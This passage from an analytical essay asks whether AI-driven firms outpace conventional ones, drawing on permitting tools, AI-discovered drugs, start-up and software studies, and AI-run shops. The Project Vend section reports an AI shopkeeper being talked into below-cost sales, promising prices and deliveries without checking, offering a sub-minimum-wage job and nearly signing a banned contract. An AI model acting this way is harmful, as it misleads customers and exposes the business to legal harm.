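Objectors can use AI too. A neighbourhood group that once sent 500 copies of the same letter could send 500 different letters, each with its own technical argument. CommentNEPA could sort them in minutes, but the agency would still have to judge whether each argument has merit. An expert who spent 15 minutes on each of 2,600 distinct comments would need 650 hours, or about 16 working weeks. AI could also draft the answers, and an agency that trusted those drafts would save most of that time. But opponents could use a careless answer against the project in court.

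An AI-driven developer might respond to objections faster than its rivals, or predict objections and change the design in advance. This would give it no advantage if the objectors wanted delay, because the agency would still have to spend time on each new argument, however quickly the developer replied.

### Who gains

The clearest benefit of pre-screening is fewer review cycles. It goes to whoever uses the tool, and in Honolulu an account is free. Suppose an AI-driven builder already checks its own plans well enough to need only 1.4 cycles, while a conventional rival needs 3.4. At about 22 days a cycle, the AI-driven builder gets its permit about 44 days sooner. If the free tool brings the rival down to 1.4 cycles too, that lead disappears. Public pre-screening therefore helps the weakest applicants most, and Seattle cites the lower barrier for inexperienced applicants as one reason for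 using it.

Having fewer review cycles also makes quick replies less valuable. Plans can spend a long time with the applicant. News From The States describes a Honolulu homeowner who blamed the city for a 400-day wait, then learned that her architect had held the plans for 208 business days. An AI-driven firm could have returned them almost at once. But a project with 3.4 review cycles has 2.4 rounds of corrections to answer, while one with 1.4 cycles has 0.4. If a conventional firm takes three weeks per round, the AI-driven firm saves about 50 days in the first case and eight in the second.

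Some of that work moves to before submission, when the applicant has to pass CivCheck. An AI-driven firm can redraw its plans in an hour and try again, while an architect with other clients may take a week. CivCheck handles only the first submission, so applicants still deal directly with the city over later corrections.

The advantage should last longer on larger projects. Seattle's test covered only small homes, and Honolulu's compulsory rule excludes commercial buildings, the ones that have become slower to approve. Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2024) reported contractors' complaints that one code review of a commercial project could take two months and that nobody passed on the first review. At that pace, a developer whose own AI eliminated two reviews would save four months, and its rivals couldn't yet get the same help from the city.

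Cities could also give priority to firms that submit good applications. Before CivCheck became compulsory, Honolulu moved applicants who used it into a priority queue, and some Seattle staff suggested earlier intake dates for firms with a record of complete applications. A priority queue shortens the wait itself, so a firm that always qualified could stay ahead on every project. A conventional firm with a careful architect could qualify too, and the advantage would shrink as more firms qualified.

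Firms have more room to gain an advantage on federal projects. Acharya and colleagues note that many agencies have, or are developing, procedures for reviewing environmental documents prepared by the project's own sponsor. A company that drafts these documents faster can submit them sooner than its rivals. The laboratory is also working on tools for applicants, according to *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026), beginning with searches that help companies prepare their documents. A conventional firm that used these tools would still have to write the statement, but it could buy an AI drafting agent to do so.

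## Whether AI-driven drug companies reach patients sooner

Drug development is a closer test of the question than building permits, because companies built around AI already compete there with conventional ones. Both must test their drugs on people and win a regulator's approval. Santoro (2026) notes that investors have put billions into AI drug companies since the early 2010s, so some of their drugs have had time to reach late trials. The test is imperfect because these companies use AI mainly to find drugs and still rely on scientists and doctors.

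### The stages and how long they take

A drug project starts with a target, usually a protein that seems to drive a disease. Researchers look for molecules that act on it, develop the best of them into a lead, and refine the lead into a candidate for testing in people. Animal tests come next, then three phases of human trials and a review by a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

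The three discovery steps conventionally take 1, 1.5 and 2 years, according to Lin (2026) in *AI到底能不能提高药物研发成功率？* ("Can AI raise the success rate of drug development?"). *Accelerating Therapeutics for Opportunities in Medicine* gives a total of five and a half years for all work before human trials, which leaves about one year for animal tests. The trial lengths below are the FDA's, as given in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The figure of 17 months between trials is from Levy, in *IQVIA 2025 report sizes up trends in new drug launches, other areas*.

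| Stage | Usual length | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| From target to first active molecules | 1 year | Most of it |
| From active molecules to a lead | 1.5 years | Most of it |
| From lead to candidate | 2 years | Much of it, though chemists still make and test molecules |
| Animal tests | About 1 year | Little, because side effects take time to appear |
| Phase I: safety and dose, 20 to 100 people | Several months | Little |
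| Phase II: signs that the drug works, up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Recruitment, but not follow-up |
| Phase III: proof that it works, 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Recruitment, but not follow-up |
| Gap between trials | 17 months | Planning and paperwork |
| Regulator's review | 6 months in one company's plan | Only what the regulator hands to AI |

Human testing as a whole took a median of ten years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that trials lengthened and that the gaps between them grew by three months. Companies use those gaps to analyse results, plan the next trial and raise money, so after discovery, an AI-driven firm could probably save the most time there. Halving one 17-month gap would save eight and a half months.

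### Rentosertib

The best-documented drug from an AI-driven company is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The disease scars the lungs, and existing drugs can slow the damage but not stop it. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, reports that the company identified the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, at the end of 2019. AI picked out the target and then helped design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* gives the time from target to drug candidate as roughly 18 months, a third of the four and a half years that Lin gives for conventional discovery.

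Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after that stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic." More than five years passed between the choice of the candidate and the start of the phase III trial in September 2026. Proffitt reports that the company has scheduled another four years for the rest of the process.

| Remaining step | Months |
|---|---|
| Enrol 320 patients | 26 |
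| Follow the last patient for 52 weeks | 12 |
| Analyse the results | 1 |
| Prepare the application for approval | 3 |
| Regulator's review | 6 |
| Total | 48 |

The office work that still delays the drug is mostly the analysis and the application, which take four months in all. If AI did both instantly, the remaining steps would go only 1.09 times as fast. Faster recruitment could save more time. Insilico expects to need about 50 hospitals and other sites, so each would enrol a patient roughly every four months. Using 100 sites would cut enrolment from 26 months to 13 if the added sites recruited equally well. AI might help to find those sites and patients, but a conventional company can also pay for more sites.

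If everything goes to plan, rentosertib will win approval in September 2030, 129 months after Insilico identified the target. Conventional discovery would have added 36 months. Insilico made discovery three times as fast, but that makes the whole project only 1.28 times as fast because the other stages still take as long, an example of Amdahl's law. The three years saved still matter to patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, whose median survival after diagnosis is two to four years.

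The saving may be smaller than that. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that Insilico took 12 to 18 months to reach a candidate across 22 projects, compared with a typical two and a half to four years. On that baseline, rentosertib saved one to two and a half years. Both comparisons are between one company's projects and an industry average, so they can't rule out that Insilico chose easier chemistry.

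### What the mid-stage trial found

Insilico tested rentosertib on 71 patients at 21 sites in China, according to *Preliminary Phase 2a readout for a novel drug*. Each patient took a randomly assigned treatment for 12 weeks, either a placebo or one of three doses, and neither patients nor doctors knew which. The trial mainly tested safety. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the drug as safe and tolerable, with rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

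The trial also measured how much air patients could force out in one breath, which falls as the lungs scar. This rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients taking 60 mg once a day, the highest once-daily dose, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that it fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 116.1 ml to a rise of 75.6 ml. Results on quality of life were largely inconclusive.

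This is encouraging but weak evidence that the drug works. Each group had only about 18 patients. If results varied as much at 60 mg as on placebo, the 119 ml difference would have a margin of error of about 136 ml, so chance alone could explain it. The company also highlights one of three doses, which makes a lucky result more likely. Insilico also has a competitor. ENV-101, another drug for the same disease, improved lung function in a 12-week trial with 41 patients, according to Pulmonary Fibrosis News' *ENV-101 shown to improve lung function in early IPF trial*.

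Insilico chose to skip a larger phase II trial in China and go straight to phase III (Citeline, *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*). That probably saves more time than any software could at this stage, but it commits the company to a four-year programme based on results from a few dozen treated patients. In September 2026, co-chief executive Ren Feng said that staff were a little nervous because nobody knew whether phase III would succeed (reported by Lin).

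Lin calls rentosertib the first drug developed entirely with generative AI to reach phase III. An antibody that Generate:Biomedicines engineered with AI started phase III earlier, in December 2025, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026*. No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. AIAIAI.FYI notes that the drug's discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, so people disagree over whether it counts as an AI-discovered drug. Overall, AI is not yet driving drug development, according to Primack and Rychlewski's 2026 article of that title.

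### How often AI-designed drugs succeed

Finding a candidate sooner doesn't help much if the drug fails, and AI-driven companies have had several failures. Recursion reorganised its research after its drug REC-994 showed limited benefit, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. Exscientia dropped a programme when a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that type had little effect, and BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug failed. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond an early trial.

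Most conventional drugs fail too. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* reports that only about 7.9% of those that enter phase I are eventually approved, so a fair comparison between AI-developed and conventional drugs needs success rates for both.

| | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered drugs, 2015 to 2023 | 21 of 24 (87.5%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| AI-enabled programmes at small companies, latest three years | 75% | About the same as similar companies without AI |
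| Industry average | 40% to 65% | 29% |

The first row comes from a 2024 study by Jayatunga and colleagues of 75 compounds from AI-driven companies, and *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts. Ten phase II results are far too few to show an advantage, because with four successes the true rate could plausibly be anything from 12% to 74%. BioSpace also reports a 40% phase II rate from ten trials, presumably the same ten. The baseline is uncertain too, since *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the historical phase II average at about 40%, not 29%.

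Newer data show a similar pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares AI-enabled programmes with others at companies of similar size, a better comparison than the industry average. AI programmes still did well in phase I, but in phase II they only matched their peers. Roland says the sample is relatively small and too few programmes had completed phase III to analyse.

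This pattern may arise because phase I mostly tests the molecule, whereas phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI is good at designing molecules with suitable properties but hasn't yet made choosing a target less risky. AI may not even be responsible for the phase I advantage. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* summarises an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway. Roland confirms that the largest group of programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target.

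If the phase I advantage is real, it is still worth having. Raising the phase I success rate from 65% to 75%, with later rates unchanged, would bring 15% more drugs to approval. But phase I failures are the least expensive failures in human trials, so avoiding one saves less money than avoiding a later failure.

### Why better candidates can matter more than speed

The stages take about 15.5 years in total, assuming the ten-year median runs to approval and follows five and a half years of earlier stages. In the figures Lin quotes, 28.9% of phase II drugs go on to phase III. The table compares halving the four and a half years of discovery with raising the phase II rate to 40%, with all other rates unchanged.

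| | Years from start to approval | Approvals per 100 drugs entering trials |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 15.5 | 7.9 |
| Discovery takes half as long | 13.25 | 7.9 |
| Phase II success rises to 40% | 15.5 | 10.9 |
| Both | 13.25 | 10.9 |

Faster discovery makes the whole project 1.17 times as fast. Better selection produces 38% more drugs from the same number of candidates. A company that put one candidate into trials each year would now average one approval every 12.7 years, and with the higher success rate, one every 9.1 years. Halving discovery time would bring every approval forward by two years and three months but leave the intervals between them as long as before. (An earlier approval is also worth more while the patent lasts.)

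More of the company's drugs would go on to phase III, so it would have to pay for more of those trials. At the conference Lin covered, Huang Xiaolu, who runs a Chinese company that sells AI advice on such decisions, said a phase III trial costs $19 million to $127 million. AI could also help the company drop weak drugs before phase III. This wouldn't directly raise the number of approvals, but it would free money for other candidates.

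Lower discovery costs are a stronger argument for an AI advantage than faster discovery. Santoro argues that finding molecules was never the costly part of making a medicine, but *Accelerating Therapeutics for Opportunities in Medicine* attributes about a third of development costs to the work before human trials. If AI halved the cost of that work, the same budget would pay for 20% more candidates, and if AI made it free, 50% more. The 50% increase would bring more approvals than the higher phase II rate does, as long as the extra candidates were equally good and the company could find enough patients for its trials.

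Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares phase II trials to a slow toll booth fed by seven lanes of traffic, where a Ferrari gets through no sooner than an old Toyota. Pearlman, drawing on the venture capitalist Bruce Booth, expects AI to supply many more drug candidates without relieving that bottleneck. Companies developing drugs for the same rare disease would also compete for patients, so each trial might recruit more slowly.

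Past advances in drug research support his scepticism. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) write that a chemist in the 1990s could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year as one in 1980, and that DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster. These gains did not bring a comparable increase in new medicines. Scannell and Bosley use a model of drug companies' decisions to show that predicting more accurately what works in people can be worth more than testing many more candidates.

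A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a laboratory test scores 1,000 molecules and the company develops the one with the highest score. The scores have a correlation of 0.5 with how well the molecules work in patients, and both follow a bell curve. The best of 1,000 scores is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen molecule will on average be 0.5 × 3.24 = 1.62 standard deviations better than the mean in patients. Testing 10,000 molecules raises this to 1.93, while testing 1,000 with a correlation of 0.6 raises it to 1.94. A modest improvement in the test therefore helps about as much as testing ten times as many molecules.

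It is much harder to say how AI would make that improvement. Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, told the same Chinese conference that scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins but none of a patient. Tian Zhenglong of Shanghai Pharma's research institute warned that companies using similar open models get similar answers. He thought companies would be most likely to stand out if they trained models on their own results, including failures, which firms rarely share. A large conventional drug company may well have records of more failures than an AI start-up has, and Bilodeau notes that several of these large companies have signed deals to use Insilico's technology.

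### Paperwork, regulators and fast routes

Conventional drug companies also use AI to prepare the documents that regulators require. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* collects their claims. Merck reports cutting the work on a reviewed first draft of a trial report from 180 hours to 80. Takeda and the software company Weave Bio report a cut from about 100 hours to 3.7 for one application to start human trials, but they compared two cases with a historical estimate. Nobody has independently replicated any of these savings.

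Even if they are right, faster report writing would not shorten development much. The software company Certara estimates that writing a trial report takes about four weeks, and that the approved version is ready an average of 83 days after the trial data are final. Instant writing would reduce that to about 55 days. Over three trials, this would save 12 weeks, or a little over 2% of the ten-year median development time.

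Regulators are adopting AI too. Roland reports that the FDA is modernising its use of AI and has drafted guidance on how companies may use it in their submissions. Japan's regulator has appointed a chief AI technology officer. Roland finds evidence that AI has raised success rates at small companies, but not that it has sped up development overall.

A fall in approval times would be hard to attribute to AI because regulators are also speeding up reviews in other ways. In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff an AI assistant, Elsa, and announced vouchers for selected drugs, which it promised to review within one to two months. A useful test would compare review times for similar drugs on the same approval route, before and after reviewers began using AI.

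Conventional companies can also use fast regulatory routes. According to IntuitionLabs, the FDA granted an Insilico cancer drug Fast Track status, which brings more frequent contact with reviewers, in July 2026. ENV-101, rentosertib's rival, has a similar European designation called PRIME. Regulators award both for the seriousness of the disease and the promise of the drug, regardless of how the company found it. Eliminating rentosertib's review would save six months and make the whole project only 1.05 times as fast, and a rival with the same exemption would save as much time.

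## What studies of firms show so far

Most of the direct evidence on whole firms comes from start-ups and software companies, which need few permits or inspections. A software start-up can find out within weeks whether AI made it more successful, while a drug company may have to wait ten years. The evidence is therefore a better guide to how much AI improves office work than to how much of that improvement remains when a firm faces long delays.

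### An experiment with 515 start-ups

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised experiment in *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), which followed 515 high-growth start-ups through an online programme at the business school INSEAD. Just over half had already launched a product and about a third had revenue, according to Buteau's summary, *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*. A computer assigned 255 start-ups to a treatment group and 260 to a control group.

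Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether firms with good AI tools gain little because they don't see where to use them. Every firm in both groups received about $25,000 worth of AI credits and software and three hours of technical training a week. The groups differed only in the content of a weekly one-hour workshop. Founders in the control group studied standard topics, such as how to identify their customers, while those in the treatment group studied companies that had reorganised around AI. FazeShift, for example, had automated all eight steps of collecting customers' payments, and at Gamma a single product manager could ship new features without an engineering team.

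| Outcome | Treated firms compared with control firms |
|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 44% more (2.7 more per firm) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Likelihood of winning paying customers | 18% higher (11 percentage points) |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital sought | 39.5% less (about $220,000) |
| Demand for labour | No change |

These are large effects for a few hours of workshops. All the firms had AI and the effects reflect the value of knowing where to use it, so the gap between a firm that uses AI well and one without any could be even larger. But the treated start-ups weren't AI-driven firms, since they planned to hire as many people as the control group did.

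The gains in revenue were largest among the most successful tenth of firms, so the typical start-up did not come close to doubling its sales. Suppose one start-up earns $11,000 and nine others earn $1,000 each. If the first earned $29,000 instead, the group's total revenue would be 1.9 times as large, rising from $20,000 to $38,000, even though the other nine gained nothing. Buteau reports some improvement at all levels, so the real gains were less lopsided than this. According to thinkingaides, in *The Mapping Problem*, the gains also didn't simply go to firms that were ahead at the start or to founders with technical backgrounds.

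A decisive advantage would produce a few very large winners, so this pattern gives some support to Patel's prediction that the best AI-driven firms will grow enormously. The pattern may not hold in construction, because a developer whose building is popular has to find another site before expanding, whereas a software start-up can serve a thousand more customers at little extra cost.

The experiment's count of tasks is its closest test of slow steps. Treated firms did more tasks they could do alone, such as building the product, designing web pages and modelling their finances. They did no more tasks that involved outsiders, such as interviewing customers or pitching to investors, who still have to find time for a meeting. Even so, the treated firms won more customers, perhaps because they had a better product to show.

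It is unclear how many of the 515 firms faced physical or regulatory steps. The abstract gives no count, and according to the study's registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), the researchers balanced the two groups by continent, progress and earlier use of AI, but not by industry. A few firms clearly did some physical or regulated work. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a field-services start-up that replaced its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and collections staff with a chain of AI modules. Another start-up used AI to check compliance and price bids, and went from no revenue to $40,000 during the programme.

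The programme lasted ten weeks, so firms like these would hardly have had time to run into a slow step. Honolulu took an average of 73 days just to decide on house permits that had not gone through pre-screening. Builders are also unlikely to see the same fall in outside capital, because office work made up only 4.8% of the cost of a building in the earlier example of two developers.

The start-up results also call for caution because founders reported their own progress each week, the capital and labour figures describe what they expected to need, and nobody measured whether the extra tasks were done well. The registration lists 585 enrolled ventures, 70 more than the paper analyses. The two groups stayed almost equal in size, which is reassuring, but the firms that left may have differed in other ways. Kim and colleagues planned to check which firms were still operating six months after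 the programme. The paper came out before then, in March 2026, too early to show whether the higher revenue lasted.

### Start-ups built around AI

In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) studied companies that founders had built around AI from the start. Their data cover start-ups funded by Y Combinator, as well as other US companies that first raised venture capital between 2020 and 2024. They compared each AI-native firm with start-ups of the same industry and age that weren't built around AI.

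The AI-native firms had 25% fewer employees but similar valuations. For example, if a typical start-up had 20 employees and a $20 million valuation, its AI-native counterpart would have 15 employees and the same valuation, or a third more value per employee. The shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% lower, and the share of engineers was 13% higher. These firms were still far from having few or no people in the office.

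This is a correlation, because founders chose whether to build around AI. Those who did may have been more experienced or picked products that need fewer staff whatever tools the firm uses. Comparing firms within an industry removes only some of these differences, because one software company may sell an app that runs by itself while another needs a large support team.

A valuation also reflects hopes about future profits, so it doesn't measure output. An investor who pays $2 million for a tenth of a company values it at $20 million, even if it has never sold anything. Investors have been very hopeful about AI. In an extreme case, the share price of the sneaker company Allbirds rose by more than 600% after it announced that it would rebrand as NewBird AI. If investors paid extra for start-ups with AI in their plans, the AI-native firms could have been valued as highly as the others while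 producing less.

Kim and Koning argue that much of the difference in size comes from what the firms sell. A start-up that sells AI bookkeeping can take on more clients without hiring more bookkeepers, because the software does the bookkeeping. A housing developer can use AI to run its office, but its product is still a building, so it has only part of this advantage. However, Marginal Revolution's blog post *AI-Native Firms* points out that the paper's results predate the newest tools, so the data may understate what a new firm could do now.

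### Large companies

The results are different for the biggest US companies. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) studied 510 companies that were in the S&P 500 share index at some point between 2016 and 2025. An AI model scored each company from 1 (no current use) to 5 (AI embedded throughout the business), based on what the company wrote about AI in its annual report. In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4.

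Yu and colleagues found no significant link between a company's score and its revenue per employee, but they did find a link between its score and profit. Among non-technology companies, this link follows a J-curve, where results get worse before they get better. Those at the pilot stage had profit margins 2.7 percentage points lower than those that weren't using AI, while those with the deepest use had margins 12.6 points higher. Yu and colleagues suggest that companies have to pay for data systems, software and reorganisation before they see the full savings. Technology companies showed no clear J-curve, and the deepest users among them had margins about 5 points higher.

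The 12.6-point figure is uncertain because only 19 non-technology companies had reached the deepest stage. Profitable companies can also afford more AI, and Yu and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the difference. Revenue per employee is a crude measure too, because it would not change if a company used AI to spend less on outside lawyers, even though profit would rise.

The companies that used AI most deeply also employed more people than similar companies that didn't use it, about 20% more outside technology and 36% more within it. Yu and colleagues think this is mainly because larger companies adopt AI sooner. The result is consistent with AI-native start-ups being smaller, since a new firm can avoid hiring people whom an old one already employs. But it means the large companies in the study were conventional firms that had added AI, so their revenue per employee can't show what an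 AI-driven firm would achieve.

### Software companies and the limits of review

Software companies don't have to wait for construction, but they show what can happen when AI does most of the production and a person still has to approve the result. Programmers submit each change to the code as a pull request, which a second person normally checks before the change becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that makes customer support software for other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. The records cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

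AI may not have caused all of this increase. He and colleagues measured how much each developer's output changed after they started using AI, and compared this with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. By this comparison, AI made developers about 1.5 times as productive. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026 and could have come from better AI models or from something unrelated, so the full effect of AI is between 1.5 and 2.09 times.

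The extra work seems to be real. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects the company had created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. This difference would favour a new firm over one with 20 years of old software, although the newer projects also used more modern programming languages.

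The company had far more trouble checking the changes than producing them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, compared with early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing them, compared with early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote comments | 39% | 21% |

The company accepted 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, while the share with written comments from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Reviewers therefore commented on about 1.7 times as many as before (3.1 × 21% ÷ 39%). If the company had still required comments on 39% of pull requests, and its reviewers had written no more than they did, it could have accepted only 1.7 times as many. It avoided this bottleneck by letting AI do more of the checking and by approving more pull requests without comment. The company could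 change its own rule within months, whereas a property developer would have to wait for the city to change how it checks plans.

It is hard to tell whether the lighter checking harmed quality. The share of changes that later had to be undone did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality but doesn't rule out hidden faults or code that will be harder to maintain. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from their first human review to acceptance than comparable changes that programmers wrote themselves.

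By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. It was still a conventional firm, since several hundred people directed the work. Conditions there were unusually favourable for AI use, because the company set no limit on what staff could spend on AI tools. Monthly spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

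### From code to finished products

A pull request is only one step towards something that customers can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gains from AI tools through to releases, the finished versions of a program that users can install. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of AI tools. The oldest suggests code as the programmer types, the next writes code alongside the programmer, and the newest works on a task alone.

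| Measure of output | After adopting AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, which Demirer and colleagues measure by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Part of the early fall in the table probably comes from AI writing more lines for each change. Very little of the gain disappears between commits and pull requests. Most of the remaining gain disappears after a programmer submits the work, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to the time people need to review, test and polish it and decide whether it is ready.

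The gap between 180% and 30% comes partly from how the researchers counted. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that they didn't estimate the effect on releases of AI agents that work alone, because those agents can't publish a release. Without those agents, coding activity rose by 140%, still far more than 30%. A new release may also contain more improvements than an old one did but still count as one release.

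Demirer and colleagues need an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next step to fit the pattern, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. If AI's contribution made up half the cost of a step, the formula from their model would give a gain of 2^(0.25/0.75), or 1.26 times, even with an unlimited amount of AI work. Software doesn't require permits or construction, so people's time alone seems enough to offset most of a very large speed-up.

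Demirer and colleagues found that new apps became more common overall across four large online stores for apps and other software, with a sharp rise in Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps were poor or people hadn't discovered them yet. Demand is less of a problem for apartment developers in expensive cities, where many people are waiting for somewhere to live. If AI helped these developers finish 30% more buildings, they could probably fill them.

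The two software studies also suggest that human bottlenecks can move. Demirer told Eastwood that AI could take over later steps too, as long as they don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. The company that He and colleagues studied had already handed much of its reviewing to AI. An AI-driven software firm could go further and automate every step from code to release, and its customers would then be the remaining limit.

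### Shops run by AI agents

People ran the companies in all these studies, but a few experiments have put AI in charge. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into selling metal cubes below cost.

The second phase went better, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025). Anthropic switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and gave the AI shopkeeper software for tracking customers, stock and costs. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI boss, which cut discounts by about 80%. But the boss approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable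 despite the boss.

The agent used to promise low prices and quick deliveries without checking either. One of the most useful changes Anthropic made was simply to have it look up both before answering a customer. This raised its prices and lengthened its delivery estimates, but made them realistic. A construction firm would need to check permit dates in the same way, because a crew that arrives before the permit can't start work.

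People still delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and helped when the agents got into trouble. The shopkeeper and its boss were ready to agree a future price for a large order of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. These mistakes did no harm in an office shop, but a developer that made similar ones about building codes or labour law could lose months.

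Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, has since tried larger businesses, including a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna. Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and deals with suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which Andon Labs' founders thought unlikely. *When an AI agent opens a new store* reports that the shop had taken in only $2,000 at the time of its coverage. Co-founder Axel Backlund said Luna could do each task individually but might lack some strategic ability that a profitable shop needs.

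Early losses are common in retail, so they don't show that a person would have done better. To find out, Andon Labs would need a second shop with the same budget, a similar location and a human manager. These experiments show that AI agents can keep a simple business going with some human help, though not always at a profit. They don't yet show an advantage over a conventional firm.

### The nearest evidence from physical industries

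None of these studies compares AI-driven firms with conventional ones in an industry where each project needs a permit. Manufacturing is somewhat closer to that case than software is, because factories make physical things. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied AI in American manufacturing using Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021, and found the same J-curve, with lower productivity and profits at first and gains later. Older businesses had the largest losses, which suggests that new firms may find it easier to organise around AI.

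Factories that adopted AI also held more half-finished goods. McElheran and colleagues see this as a sign of how costly it is to adjust production. The goods may also have piled up because one stage of production sped up before the next could keep pace, as happened with code waiting for review. The data predate today's AI systems, and a factory doesn't need a new permit for each item it makes.

In the S&P 500 data, few companies in industries that deal with buildings and equipment use AI deeply. In 2025, about 10% of real estate companies and 6% of makers of capital goods, such as machinery, scored 4 or 5, compared with 77% of software and services companies. Only one real estate company scored 5, and it may own buildings rather than construct them, so researchers can't learn much from it about AI-driven developers.

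A useful study would follow similar apartment buildings by AI-driven and other developers in the same cities, from the purchase of the site until people move in. It would need to include abandoned projects and separate the days when officials had the plans from the days when the developer did. If project times for similar buildings had a standard deviation of 12 months, a standard rule of thumb suggests the study would need only 16 × (12/6)² = 64 buildings from each kind of developer to have a good chance of detecting a six-month lead.

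The main obstacle is how long projects take. In the earlier worked example, a conventional developer's project took 30 months in a fast city and 61 in a slow one, so projects started in January 2026 would finish in mid-2028 and early 2031. Their permit records would be available sooner.

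## When a lead in time lasts and when rivals close it

A six-month lead is worth more in some markets than in others. It lasts longer when early sales bring something that later firms can't get, or when rivals take longer to learn to work as fast.

### Markets with one winner and markets with many

Suppose ten developers want the same city-owned site, which would bring a profit of $1 million, and the city gives it to whoever files the first complete application. If all ten are equally fast, each has a one in ten chance, worth $100,000 on average. A developer that can always file a day before the others is certain to win, so its one-day lead is worth $900,000. Filing another six months earlier would add nothing. Patents, exclusive licences and places in a limited queue can work the same way.

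This advantage is large, but it shrinks if a second developer buys the same software. Each firm then wins half the time, and the first firm's average gain falls to $500,000.

Now suppose that each developer has its own site and the city has enough renters to fill every building. A building of 20 flats costs $5 million, of which the developer has already paid $1 million for the land. Finishing six months earlier brings in an extra $300,000 in rent, at $2,500 a month per flat. Running costs take $120,000 of that. The developer also has to spend the other $4 million six months sooner, which costs $120,000 in interest at 6% a year. The lead is therefore worth $60,000, or 1.2% of the cost of the building.

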